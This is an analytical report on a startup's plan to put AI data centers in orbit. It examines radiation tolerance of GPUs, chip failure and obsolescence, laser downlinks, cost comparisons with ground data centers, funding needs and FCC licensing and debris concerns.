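Shielding doesn't have to be very heavy. A 10-millimeter layer of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box around five standard racks side by side would weigh about 700 kilograms. If the racks sit inside the rocket's hull, 2 to 3 millimeters of steel already provide most of that protection. Each added layer helps less, because the fastest protons go through it. Another 10 millimeters of aluminum would add 700 kilograms or more and might cut the dose by a third.

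### Google's chips in a proton beam

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's Trillium AI chip and its host server in a 67-million-volt proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They ran memory tests, computing tests and a language model while the beam hit the chip. The memory started to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose they gave any single chip.

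Errors were much more common than permanent damage. The table applies the measured rates to a satellite with 360 GPUs and 180 host processors, the same number as five Vera Rubin racks contain.

| Event | Average dose per event | One satellite at 650 km | One satellite at 800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | 17 rads | 9 a day | 17 a day |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | 3 a day | 7 a day |
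| Host computer crash | 210 rads | one every 3 days | one every 34 hours |
| AI chip crash | 5,000 rads | 11 a year | 22 a year |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip answering one request per second would make a silent error in about one in 3 million answers. They consider this rate probably acceptable for answering requests but say training needs more study.

The test results are encouraging for five years in orbit at 800 kilometers, but much less so at 1,000. The beam could deliver five years' dose in as little as 90 seconds or as long as half a day, so the test didn't measure the effects of years of heating and cooling. It also used only protons, while the heavier particles in cosmic rays can cause short circuits that destroy a chip. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has more silicon for particles to hit than the tested chip, and smaller transistors. Chips had long been getting less sensitive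 to radiation, but that trend has ended at such small sizes.

A test from September 2026 suggests that radiation hitting the circuits around the chip can also cause failures. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small image-recognition model on an unprotected programmable chip in a proton beam. The beam caused both outages and wrong outputs with no error signal. All nine episodes began under a wide beam that also covered the memory and other parts of the board, and none began under a narrower beam centered on the chip.

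Engineers can catch many of these errors. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair small mistakes. In lockstep processing, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as common on spacecraft, two chips do the same calculation and compare the results. Duplicating every calculation would halve the satellite's output. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends duplicating only critical calculations, saving progress regularly and checking outputs before anyone uses them. The satellite could save progress more often when it passes through the worst radiation.

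### What have chips in orbit shown?

Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU two generations older than Rubin, went into orbit on a test satellite in November 2025, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. The satellite's owner, the startup Starcloud, used it to run one of Google's language models and train a tiny one on Shakespeare's works, which showed that a data center GPU can do useful work in orbit. The test is weak evidence about whether such chips would last five years at Cowboy Space's altitude, because the satellite flew lower than the space station and carried only one H100. Even if half of all chips failed each year, a single chip would have an even chance of lasting a year.

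Ordinary servers have a longer record in orbit. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has run them on the space station since 2017, according to Data Center Frontier. The first one worked for well over a year, but nine of its 20 solid-state drives failed. A satellite needs storage as well as GPUs, so it would have to carry spare drives.

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack for orbit. The first launch is planned for 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*, reports that Kyber Galaxy tolerates radiation, can recover from single-event effects and weighs about half a tonne. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Nvidia's design notes include no figures for sustained performance on an operating satellite.

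Nvidia intends the design as a reference for other space companies, so Cowboy Space might be able to use it. Five units would weigh about 2.5 tonnes, which is 1.5 tonnes less than the racks in this report's lightest mass estimate for Big Iron. That would be a large saving on a satellite with almost no spare mass.

Yaffe's June slides include no results from Cowboy Space's own particle tests. Reason-2, the 2027 test satellite, is meant to measure the GPUs' performance in orbit and the effects of radiation.

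Testing even a few GPUs in orbit could give useful error rates within months. At 800 kilometers, each would have about 18 silent errors a year if it ran continuously and behaved like Google's chip. But a satellite launched in mid-2027 would receive less than a third of a five-year radiation dose before Big Iron's planned first flight, so Cowboy Space would have to commit to its first full-size satellite before it knew how long the chips last.

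### How many chips would still work after five years?

In a ground data center, technicians replace broken chips. In 2024, Meta published failure data from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the GPUs failing each year. Some of these chips probably needed only a restart, so the table also shows a rate of 3 percent. Neither rate includes extra failures from radiation or launch.

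The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack sit in groups of four on boards called blades. If the satellite can't isolate a broken GPU, it may lose the whole blade.

| GPUs failing per year | Working after five years | Working if each failure disables a blade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 309 of 360 (86 percent) | 196 (54 percent) |
| 9 percent | 225 of 360 (62 percent) | 55 (15 percent) |

So the ability to switch off one GPU and keep its neighbors running matters more than the exact failure rate. If Cowboy Space can do that, an average of 80 to 93 percent of the satellite's original GPUs would be working over the five years. A failed pump, power converter or solar wing could still shut down many chips at once.

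The simplest remedy is to launch spare GPUs. To have 360 working after five years at the higher failure rate, the satellite would need about 577 at launch, or eight racks instead of five. The three extra racks would add at least 1.5 tonnes. It may be better to accept the losses, because a failed chip leaves more power and cooling for the others, and the solar wings will produce less power as they age.

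### Old chips and new models

The surviving chips would also fall behind newer ones. Nvidia says a Vera Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt as its GB200 rack, which reached customers less than two years earlier. That is a vendor's best case. But even if output per megawatt grew by only half each year, a five-year-old satellite with all its chips working would produce 13 percent as much as a new one of the same power.

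On the ground, an operator can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling. On a Big Iron satellite, the chips, power supply and cooling all go out of service together. Longer-lasting satellites would require fewer launches, but after ten years their chips would be badly out of date.

Old chips in orbit run on free sunlight and don't take up a grid connection that newer chips could use, so they could stay in service as long as customers had simpler work for them. The payload is "hardware agnostic", according to Yaffe's slides, so Cowboy Space can also put newer chips in each new satellite. It may have to do so from the start, because Vera Rubin will be about two years old by late 2028.

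### Why answering requests is easier than training

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model runs on a small group of chips to produce the answer, a process called inference. One rack can run a large model, so each satellite could answer many users on its own. If an error interrupts an answer, the system can send the request again. If every uncorrectable memory error and host crash stopped one rack for ten minutes, a satellite at 800 kilometers would lose only about 1 percent of its computing.

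Training a large model requires much more coordination. Thousands of chips process different parts of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Training a model on 100,000 GPUs in orbit would require nearly 280 Big Iron satellites. At Google's measured rates, a group that size orbiting at 800 kilometers would have an uncorrectable memory error every 46 seconds. Meta's training run on the ground had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, which scales to about every half hour for 100,000 GPUs.

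The links between satellites would be another bottleneck. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) compares a one-gigawatt ground data center with 8,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart. If the satellites form a flat grid and each connects to its four neighbors, only about 89 links join the two halves of the network. A cube-shaped formation raises that to 400. A ground network has at least 4,000 paths between its halves, and many more if each rack has several cables. Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive.

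Google is more hopeful about linking satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose flying 81 of them within a kilometer of a central point, connected by laser links of about 10 terabits per second. Their laboratory test has reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction. Cowboy Space could train small models on a single satellite without these links.

### Could lasers carry enough data through the clouds?

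The orbital data centers could handle work that sends and receives text, if Cowboy Space builds enough ground stations. The company has not published the capacity of its laser links, but SpaceX's Starlink satellites exchange about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. NASA's TBIRD mission reached 200 gigabits per second between low orbit and the ground in 2023.

Text takes up very little of the link's capacity. If a satellite generated ten million tokens a second, at 5 bytes each, it would send down 0.4 gigabits per second. Receiving twenty times as much text from users would add 8 gigabits per second. Training would need far more bandwidth, because Google's chips exchange hundreds of gigabits per second each. One Starlink-class link shared among 360 GPUs would give each less than 0.3 gigabits per second.

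Clouds block infrared lasers, so the company needs ground stations at sites with different weather. If each of five sites were cloudy 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be cloudy at once for about 21 hours a year. The satellites could pass data to one another until it reached a clear site. But the clear sites would have to handle all the traffic, because the radio backup isn't meant for customers' data.

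The dawn-dusk orbit also adds delay. A user near the equator at noon could be 10,000 kilometers from the nearest satellite, which adds about 70 milliseconds to a round trip. Chatbot users would hardly notice, but the delay could matter for fast trading or games.

### Who has signed up?

Reason-2 is due to process weather data from NOAA, the clearest example of a computing customer so far. Yaffe's slides name three partners: Lockheed Martin for beaming power on the Moon, a US national energy laboratory for solar cells, and Nvidia for chips. None of these agreements is an order for computing in orbit.

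Processing data from other satellites may be the easiest service to sell first. A satellite that photographs a flood, for example, could send its images to an orbital data center, which would pick out the flooded areas and send down a small map. Data Center Frontier also expects early demand from defense and scientific users. These customers could provide enough work for a few satellites, but a fleet of thousands would have to compete with ground data centers for everyday AI requests.

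## Could orbital computing cost less than a data center on the ground?

Possibly in the long run, but probably not by 2031, the date Cowboy Space has reportedly given. Chips cost about the same in either place, so the satellite and its launch must cost no more than the building and electricity they replace. That allows about $9 million per megawatt. Even a mass-produced Big Iron satellite with a reused booster might cost $29 million without its chips, and the first ones would cost far more. (Figures without a named source are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

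### What has Cowboy Space claimed?

Nexithon Technologies reports that Bhatt says Big Iron puts Cowboy Space on a path to cost parity, the point at which computing in orbit costs no more than the same computing on the ground. It adds that Cowboy Space has pointed to parity around 2031, but doesn't say which of its listed sources (the company's press release, Payload and Space.com) gave that date.

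Cowboy Space has not published the assumptions behind the claim. Yaffe's June slides describe infrastructure costs as "dramatically reduced" and energy in orbit as free. The legal notice at the end mentions "illustrative cost and margin economics", but the slides filed with the FCC contain no such figures. The company may have shown them only to investors.

### How much can a satellite cost?

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two small clusters of Nvidia chips that each draw 30.5 kilowatts. The computing hardware costs $981,000 in orbit and $986,000 on the ground, or about $32 million per megawatt. Forethought uses $25.6 million per megawatt. The calculations below use $30 million both in orbit and on the ground.

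On the ground, the operator also pays for a building and electricity. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the infrastructure for a grid-connected data center costs $12–15 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, so a satellite that works for five years replaces a third of that cost. Running one megawatt of chips for five years takes 43,800 megawatt-hours, which costs $3.1 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. In the same study, cooling and other overhead add 35 percent to electricity use.

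| Ground costs per megawatt, without chips | Five years |
|---|---|
| Building, grid connection and cooling equipment | $4–5 million |
| Electricity for the chips | $3.1 million |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | $1.1 million |
| **Total** | **$8–9 million** |

To match the cost of a data center on the ground, the satellite and its launch can therefore cost about $9 million. If electricity cost $87 per megawatt-hour, as Nishball and colleagues assume, the limit would rise by $1 million. The building on the ground would still be there for two more generations of chips after the first five years, so a comparison that covered only those years and treated the building as worthless afterward would overstate the limit at $16–19 million.

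Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the ground total once the chips are included. Free sunlight therefore can't save much by itself.

The lightest estimate for Big Iron puts the whole satellite at 22 tonnes, including its rocket stage and racks. At that weight, $9 million is about $400 per kilogram, which has to cover the launch as well as the hardware. By comparison, a new Boeing 737 costs roughly $1,200 per kilogram.

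Turyshev finds a similarly tight limit. If the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, nearly twice the lightest estimate for Big Iron, building and launching it can cost only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, not counting the cost of ground links, operations or lost computing.

### What would the launch cost?

SpaceX's public price for a full Falcon 9 is about $3,400 per kilogram to low orbit. Nishball and colleagues use $1,400–1,800, which is probably closer to what a launch costs SpaceX itself. *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, uses about $1,500, as does Forethought. Launching 22 tonnes would cost $75 million at the public price or $33 million at $1,500 per kilogram, both well above the $9 million limit.

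Forecasts of much cheaper launches mostly depend on SpaceX's Starship. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If that continues, the price could drop below $200 by about 2035, but SpaceX would have to fly Starship about 180 times a year. They estimate a price of $300 with 70 percent fewer flights.

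Reusing the upper stage greatly reduces launch costs. Forethought estimates that Starship would cost $228 per kilogram if SpaceX used each booster ten times and each upper stage once, and $93 if it used both ten times. Big Iron can't save money this way, but its upper stage still has value in orbit.

For Big Iron, it makes sense to count the upper stage as part of the satellite's cost and everything else as the launch cost. Elon Musk said in 2020 that flying a reused Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $15 million, including about $10 million for a new upper stage. That leaves about $5 million for refurbishing the booster, propellant and work at the pad. Big Iron is larger and its maker has less experience, so $11 million per flight is a reasonable guess once the company routinely reuses boosters. That is $500 for each of the satellite's 22,000 kilograms.

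Propellant would be a small part of the cost of a launch. At the prices Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use, a full load of methane and liquid oxygen would cost about $260,000. Most of the money would go to people, repairs and the booster itself, so the cost per launch depends on how often the rocket flies.

### What would the satellite cost?

Without its racks, the light satellite weighs about 18 tonnes. SpaceX makes thousands of Starlink satellites a year, and they probably cost around $1,000 per kilogram. At the same cost per kilogram, a Big Iron satellite would cost $18 million, including the rocket stage. Adding $11 million for the launch gives $29 million, over three times the limit.

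The chips make the overall gap smaller. A complete satellite would cost $59 million, while a megawatt on the ground costs $39 million over five years. But some of the computing in orbit will be lost to failed launches and broken chips. The cost of a year of working computing is:

cost per megawatt-year = (C + B + P) ÷ (L × (1 − f))

- C is the cost of the chips, $30 million.
- B is the cost of building the satellite, including the upper stage.
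- P is the cost of the launch.
- L is the satellite's working life in years.
- f is the share of the planned computing that is lost.

The first row of the table uses an $18 million satellite, a launch price of $500 per kilogram, a five-year life and a 10 percent loss. Each of the next seven rows changes one of these values. The ground cost is based on chips lasting five years, or ten in the rows where the satellite lasts ten years.

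| Case | Orbit, per megawatt-year | Ground, per megawatt-year | Orbit compared with ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $13.1 million | $7.8 million | 1.7 times |
| Launch at $1,500 per kg | $18.0 million | $7.8 million | 2.3 times |
| Launch at $100 per kg | $11.2 million | $7.8 million | 1.4 times |
| Satellite lasts 3 years | $21.9 million | $7.8 million | 2.8 times |
| Satellite lasts 10 years | $6.6 million | $4.8 million | 1.4 times |
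| 5 percent of computing lost | $12.4 million | $7.8 million | 1.6 times |
| 30 percent of computing lost | $16.9 million | $7.8 million | 2.2 times |
| Satellite built for $500 per kg | $11.1 million | $7.8 million | 1.4 times |
| All four improvements together | $4.3 million | $4.8 million | 0.9 times |

To compete on cost with a data center on the ground, Cowboy Space would have to make its satellites much more cheaply than SpaceX makes Starlinks and also fly its rocket cheaply. Even if launches were free, orbital computing would still cost about 1.4 times as much, because the satellite alone costs twice the limit.

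Losing chips adds a lot to the cost because chips are the most expensive part. If a fifth of the computing is lost, the company would have to buy $7.5 million of extra chips to get a full megawatt. That would use up most of the $9 million before it paid for any steel or solar cells. The ground figures leave out replacement chips, so they slightly understate the cost of computing on the ground.

The ten-year cases are also less attractive than they look, because the chips would be badly out of date by then.

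### Why do published estimates disagree?

The June 2026 estimate that orbital computing costs about three times as much as computing on the ground probably comes from Nishball and colleagues. They calculate that a 30.5-kilowatt cluster needs $4.1 million of capital in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. They put the cost of each working GPU-hour at $10.91 in orbit, more than four times the $2.49 on the ground. They assume that space infrastructure lasts five years instead of 15, that investors want a higher return for the risk, and that the operator needs 20 percent spare GPUs.

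| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Orbit compared with ground |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Nov. 2025 | $200 by about 2035 | launch alone costs about as much as ground electricity |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | about $3,400 today | launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the limit for launch and satellite |
| Forethought, May 2026 | $250, $100 or $50 | 1.3, 0.9 or 0.8 times |
| Nishball and colleagues, June 2026 | $1,400–1,800 today, about $250 later | over 4 times today, 1.3 times by the early 2030s, equal around 2040 |
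| Elbert and colleagues, Aug. 2026 | about $1,500 today, perhaps $100 later | 2.5 to 3 times today, 1.5 times in a decade, 1.1 times at best |

The main disagreement is over how much cheaper the hardware will get. Nishball and colleagues' figures for 2026, scaled up to a megawatt, come to about $102 million for the satellite and launch. Forethought's middle case comes to $9.4 million for everything except the chips, less than a tenth as much. It assumes that SpaceX flies each Starship about ten times and that companies have made servers and cooling systems lighter.

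Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of powering a data center on the ground. They estimate that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's Starlink v2 would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of its power. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on each kilowatt of electricity. Their comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and they say it isn't a full economic analysis.

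Elbert and colleagues assume that engineers have solved the technical problems and still find that orbit costs more. Over 20 years, they estimate a cost per megawatt of $660–750 million in space and $230–300 million on the ground. If launch costs fell by two-thirds and satellites weighed half as much, orbit would cost 1.5 times as much as the ground with a 10 percent satellite failure rate and 1.8 times as much with a 30 percent rate. Those results are close to the starting case above.

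The cost comparison also depends on the type of ground data center. Forethought's five-year total per gigawatt is $37.6 billion for a grid-connected site and $42.5 billion for an off-grid site that relies on batteries. Brendan Burke, in The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*, thinks reusable rockets could improve the economics of orbital computing faster than expected, within five years or possibly two. But The Futurum Group expects orbit to match off-grid sites first and grid-connected sites to stay cheaper for most work. Cowboy Space's claim is easier to meet if it means parity with an off-grid site.

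Companies that plan to sell orbital computing tend to be more optimistic. SpaceX said in its May 2026 IPO filing that it expected computing in space to improve "token economics", meaning the cost of AI output. Musk has said space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. The startup Starcloud says it could compete with ground data centers once Starship launches cost less than about $500 per kilogram, according to isstracker.pl's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*. In the table of cases above, that launch price isn't low enough unless the satellite also gets much cheaper.

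The consulting firm Bain thinks launch costs per unit of computing could fall by up to 80 percent by 2035. In *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*, it expects orbital computing to come close to the cost of a data center on the ground only if solar arrays and radiators also become cheaper and racks become more powerful. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study funded by the European Space Agency, cites recent research that found that orbital computing is not yet competitive, and it calls for a full comparison of costs and revenue.

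### Could Cowboy Space reach parity by 2031?

In May 2026, Forethought wrote that orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on track. That means 2029 to 2031, which matches Cowboy Space's reported date. But the forecast relies on a rocket with two reusable stages that can carry about ten times as much as Big Iron.

Cowboy Space would have to bring its own costs down. Suppose the first satellite and its launch cost $102 million excluding chips, as the 2026 figures from Nishball and colleagues suggest. That figure is optimistic for a startup's first rocket. If the cost per satellite then fell by 20 percent each time the total number built doubled, the pace that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found for launch prices, it would reach $9 million after about 1,900 satellites.

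If the company launched one satellite in 2028 and doubled its launches every year, it would have launched more than 1,900 in total by the end of 2038. By the end of 2031 it would have launched only 15, and the 15th would still cost about $43 million without chips. For orbital computing to match the cost of a ground data center in 2031, its costs would have to fall much faster, ground data centers would have to become much more expensive, or both.

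Ground data centers do become that expensive in Nishball and colleagues' "Elon Musk" scenario, where annual additions of ground capacity peak in 2028 and then stay low while chip factories keep expanding. In that scenario, orbital computing costs nearly the same as computing on the ground by the early 2030s, mainly because companies have more chips than they can run on Earth.

### Is it worth paying more to start sooner?

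A company might pay more for orbital computing if the alternative is waiting years for electricity. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports that securing power for a new AI data center can take five to 15 years in some places. It also notes that a few servers launched before a ground project gets its power would not match a large data center.

Starting early can be very valuable. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a megawatt of AI capacity earns $12–13 million a year, and that bringing 200 MW online six months early is worth $400–500 million, which works out to $4–5 million per megawatt for each year saved. In the starting case, orbit costs about $27 million more per megawatt than the ground over five years, so an orbital data center would have to start five to seven years earlier to make up the difference.

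That is about as long as the grid waits that Cowboy Space cites. A data center that joined a five-to-seven-year queue in 2026 would get its power between 2031 and 2033. Big Iron won't fly before late 2028, and other rockets' histories suggest 2030 to 2032, so most of its head start over the grid could be gone. The argument would be fairly strong for a customer at the back of the longest queues if Big Iron were flying today.

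Customers can also avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the infrastructure costs $15–20 million per megawatt and the power costs $110–170 per megawatt-hour. Over five years, the total excluding chips is about $12–17 million per megawatt, compared with $9 million on the grid and $29 million for the satellite and launch. The on-site figure is probably a little high, because the electricity price already includes some of the generating equipment.

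On-site power also faces delays, because turbine makers have limited capacity before 2030 and operators need air-quality permits. Nishball and colleagues still expect it to supply half of new AI data center capacity by 2028. A reader commenting on Forethought's study argues that companies can increase production of gas turbines far more easily than that of satellites and rockets. For most customers, gas would provide much of the speed of orbital computing at a lower cost.

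A shortage of chips would further weaken the case for orbital computing. Nishball and colleagues think chip production, not electricity, will limit AI for the next few years. Moving chips to orbit wouldn't ease that shortage, and a failed launch would destroy five racks that could have been in use on the ground.

Cowboy Space could also make a profit without reaching parity, but only with a much cheaper satellite. A satellite that lost a tenth of its computing would earn about $11 million a year at the rate above. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors in space data centers currently want a return of 15 percent. Paying for a $59 million satellite over five years with that return would take $17.6 million a year. To break even, the satellite would have to cost about $38 million, which leaves only $8 million for everything except the chips. Its income would probably also fall as its chips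 aged.

Specialized customers might pay enough to cover the extra cost of computing in orbit. Starcloud says it can charge 100 or even 1,000 times as much per GPU-hour for some processing there. Elbert and colleagues think governments might pay extra to keep sensitive data away from foreign networks. They expect orbital data centers to make up 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 despite their higher cost.

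That market is still very small. Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026) names only one company in the field with a published price list, the software startup Satlyt, which sells pilot projects from $5,000. A few unusually well-paid jobs could support Cowboy Space's first satellites, but not thousands of them.

### How much money would the company need?

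The table uses the same falling costs as the parity estimate, starting at $102 million for the first satellite and its launch, plus $30 million of chips for each satellite. It leaves out failed launches and the cost of developing the rocket, factories and launch sites.

| Satellites | Satellites and launches | Chips | Total | Compared with the $365 million raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | 2.6 times |
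| 100 | $3.3 billion | $3 billion | $6.3 billion | 17 times |
| 20,000 | $124 billion | $600 billion | $724 billion | about 2,000 times |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that costs keep falling until a satellite and its launch cost just over $4 million. At the starting case's $59 million per complete satellite, the fleet would cost about $1.2 trillion. Yaffe's slides cite a forecast of $6.7 trillion in spending on all data center infrastructure through 2030, so even the lower total would be a large share of that spending.

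Cowboy Space would not need all of this money at once. It could use income from early satellites to pay for later ones. Alternatively, customers could buy the chips themselves and pay the company for power, cooling and launch, which would remove $600 billion from the largest total. But if satellites last five years, the fleet would need about $120 billion of new chips every year, whoever paid for them.

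Ten satellites are a more realistic target for investors. The $365 million the company has raised would buy the chips for 12 satellites, with nothing left for rockets. Data Center Frontier calls the $275 million round significant for a startup but small next to the cost of developing both a launch system and an orbital data center.

The company raised that round in May, before AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. It may now have to accept a lower valuation or show more working hardware before its next round. Higher financing costs would also hurt, because a satellite operator pays almost all its costs before serving its first customer, while a ground operator pays for electricity as it uses it. If investors wanted a 20 percent return instead of 15, each $59 million satellite would have to earn another $2.1 million a year.

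A longer slump could make chips cheaper, but it would also reduce what customers pay for computing and shorten the queues for power. Cowboy Space needs those queues to stay long until its rocket flies regularly.

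## Will regulators allow 20,000 satellites of this size?

On paper, probably. In November 2026 the FCC licensed a fleet fifty times as large for SpaceX, and its new rules favor any application that meets the written requirements. Debris is a bigger obstacle. All of Cowboy Space's satellites would fly above 600 kilometers, where the FCC has not yet accepted SpaceX's debris plan either. The rocket and its launch sites also need approval from the FAA. (Figures without a named source are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

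### The application so far

Cowboy Space applied to the FCC in May 2026. The agency's own notice, *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), dates the filing to May 11, while Forrester gives May 14.

On June 12 the FCC accepted the application for filing, which means only that it looked complete enough to consider. The FCC kept the right to return the application if a closer look showed that it broke the rules, and the decision may also depend on applications ahead of it in the queue.

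Six days later the company presented Yaffe's slides to one FCC commissioner and to the staff of another. Public comments followed in July. Cowboy Space answered its opponents in a single filing, and CSE, a group that campaigns to protect the space environment, then filed a reply.

On August 28 the FCC wrote to Cowboy Space to ask for missing details, including the size of the satellites, according to SatNews' *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). Nobody can calculate a satellite's collision risk without knowing its size. The company published the satellites' 132 by 73 meter outline in October, so the FCC can now check that risk if the application contains the same figures.

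As of November 25, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's orbital data centers (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026), and Cowboy Space was still waiting for approval.

### The three waivers

The FCC's notice lists seven rules that Cowboy Space wants it to waive. The June slides name three main requests:

- **Processing round.** The FCC normally considers rival applications for the same radio frequencies together, so that the operators can share them. Cowboy Space wants the FCC to consider its application alone.
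- **Surety bond.** An operator puts up money that it loses if it doesn't build its satellites. Cowboy Space doesn't want to post a bond.
- **Deployment milestones.** The older rule gave an operator six years to launch half of its satellites and three more years to launch the rest, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. Cowboy Space wants an exemption.

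These rules exist mainly to stop companies from reserving radio frequencies they never use. Cowboy Space argues that the rules don't fit a constellation that communicates mostly by laser. Its satellites would use radio only as a backup and would accept interference from other users without causing any.

That is a good argument about radio, but it doesn't address crowding in orbit. Secure World Foundation, which works on keeping space usable, pointed out in its *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) that international coordination of radio frequencies doesn't fully cover systems that rely on lasers. It asked the FCC to deny or postpone all the waivers until the company supplied more technical detail.

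Rules the FCC adopted on July 22 have since made the three main waivers largely unnecessary. Under *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (FCC, 2026), a company can choose whether to join a processing round. If it joins, it gets a defined place in frequency sharing but must post a $10 million bond and meet the old deadlines. If it stays out, it owes no bond and gets longer deadlines, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists: one satellite within seven years, 10 percent of the fleet within nine, half within 12 and all within 14.

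Cowboy Space applied under the old rules, but SpaceX's license already has the longer deadlines and requires no bond, so Cowboy Space would probably get the same terms.

### What would the deadlines require?

The table assumes the FCC grants the license at the start of 2027. The last three columns show how many satellites Cowboy Space would have launched by each deadline, starting with one in 2028, at the growth rates used earlier for Big Iron. These totals include satellites that would have stopped working by then.

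| Deadline | Old rule | New rule | Launches double yearly | Launches triple yearly | Falcon's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2033 | 10,000 | none | 31 | 121 | 13 |
| Start of 2034 | none | 1 | 63 | 364 | 20 |
| Start of 2036 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 255 | 3,280 | 46 |
| Start of 2039 | none | 10,000 | 2,047 | over 10,000 | 106 |
| Start of 2041 | none | 20,000 | 8,191 | over 20,000 | 198 |

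Cowboy Space could meet the first deadline even if Big Iron's first successful flight slipped to 2033, as long as it kept the one satellite from that flight in place for 90 days. The 2036 deadline is much harder. If launches doubled every year, the company would by then have launched only 13 percent of the satellites it needed.

Missing a deadline might not matter much. Under the old rules, the FCC limited a late operator to the satellites it had already launched. Systems in a processing round now lose priority instead. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 1* explains that the FCC made this change to avoid leaving companies with permanently unfinished constellations. The longer deadlines come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. If an operator misses the 10 percent deadline, the ITU cuts its planned fleet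 to ten times the number in orbit. If the FCC did the same, a company with 255 satellites could still build 2,550.

Amazon's 2020 FCC license required it to launch half of its roughly 3,200 internet satellites by July 2026, and it fell far short. In June the FCC let it continue, but each month of delay now weakens its rights to radio frequencies, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. This harms Amazon, which sells internet access by radio, but a similar penalty would have very little effect on Cowboy Space, because the company plans to send customers' data by laser and isn't asking for protected frequencies.

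The deadlines probably won't stop Cowboy Space, but they won't force it to build 20,000 satellites, so a license for that many would be weak evidence that the company can launch them.

### What do the opponents want?

The FCC will take some objections more seriously than others. Its chairman wrote in letters to Congress in July that the agency's authority over satellites covers radio interference, efficient use of frequencies, foreign ownership and orbital debris (Carr, 2026). The FCC also presumes that an application that follows its rules serves the public interest. When it adopted those rules, it said it wanted companies to be able to operate hundreds of thousands of satellites.

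Secure World Foundation's strongest objection is about debris, which the FCC does regulate. The usual safety limits apply to each satellite separately, and the foundation argues that small risks add up in a very large fleet. It gives three examples, which come to the following for 20,000 satellites:

| Limit for each satellite | Expected total for 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 99 percent chance of successful disposal | 200 dead satellites left in orbit |
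| 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision | 20 collisions |
| 1-in-10,000 chance that falling debris injures or kills someone | 2 people |

If satellites last five years, these totals would recur every five years.

Cowboy Space promises in its application that its satellites will meet the FCC's disposal rules. Secure World Foundation replies that this promise is too general, because the rules require a numerical risk assessment. The foundation is right, because the FCC cannot check a promise to comply without those numbers.

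The foundation also wants the FCC to license the fleet in phases, starting with a demonstration. Cowboy Space says it can begin commercial service with a single satellite and add more over time, so it would be years before a license for only the first hundred slowed it down, though the smaller license would impress investors less.

Environmental groups want a longer pause. In Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, a coalition asks the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it has studied their combined effect on the environment. Cowboy Space, by contrast, argues in its slides that a data center in orbit avoids the land use, water use and waste heat of one on the ground. That is true, but the slides omit the effects of thousands of launches and re-entries a year.

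Astronomers worry about bright satellites and radio noise. The American Astronomical Society (2026) raised the issue of growing satellite numbers in comments on a similar application by Starcloud, and said it was "disheartened and dismayed" when the FCC approved SpaceX's fleet. Cowboy Space's satellites would be nearly twice as long as SpaceX's, which are 70 to 75 meters long according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The June slides include a promise of safe operation but don't mention astronomy.

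The orbit might help a little, because the wings would face the Sun and send most of their glare back toward the day side of the Earth. For much of the year, people on the night side would mostly see the wings' unlit backs. But the satellites would crowd the sky around dawn and dusk, when astronomers search for asteroids close to the Sun.

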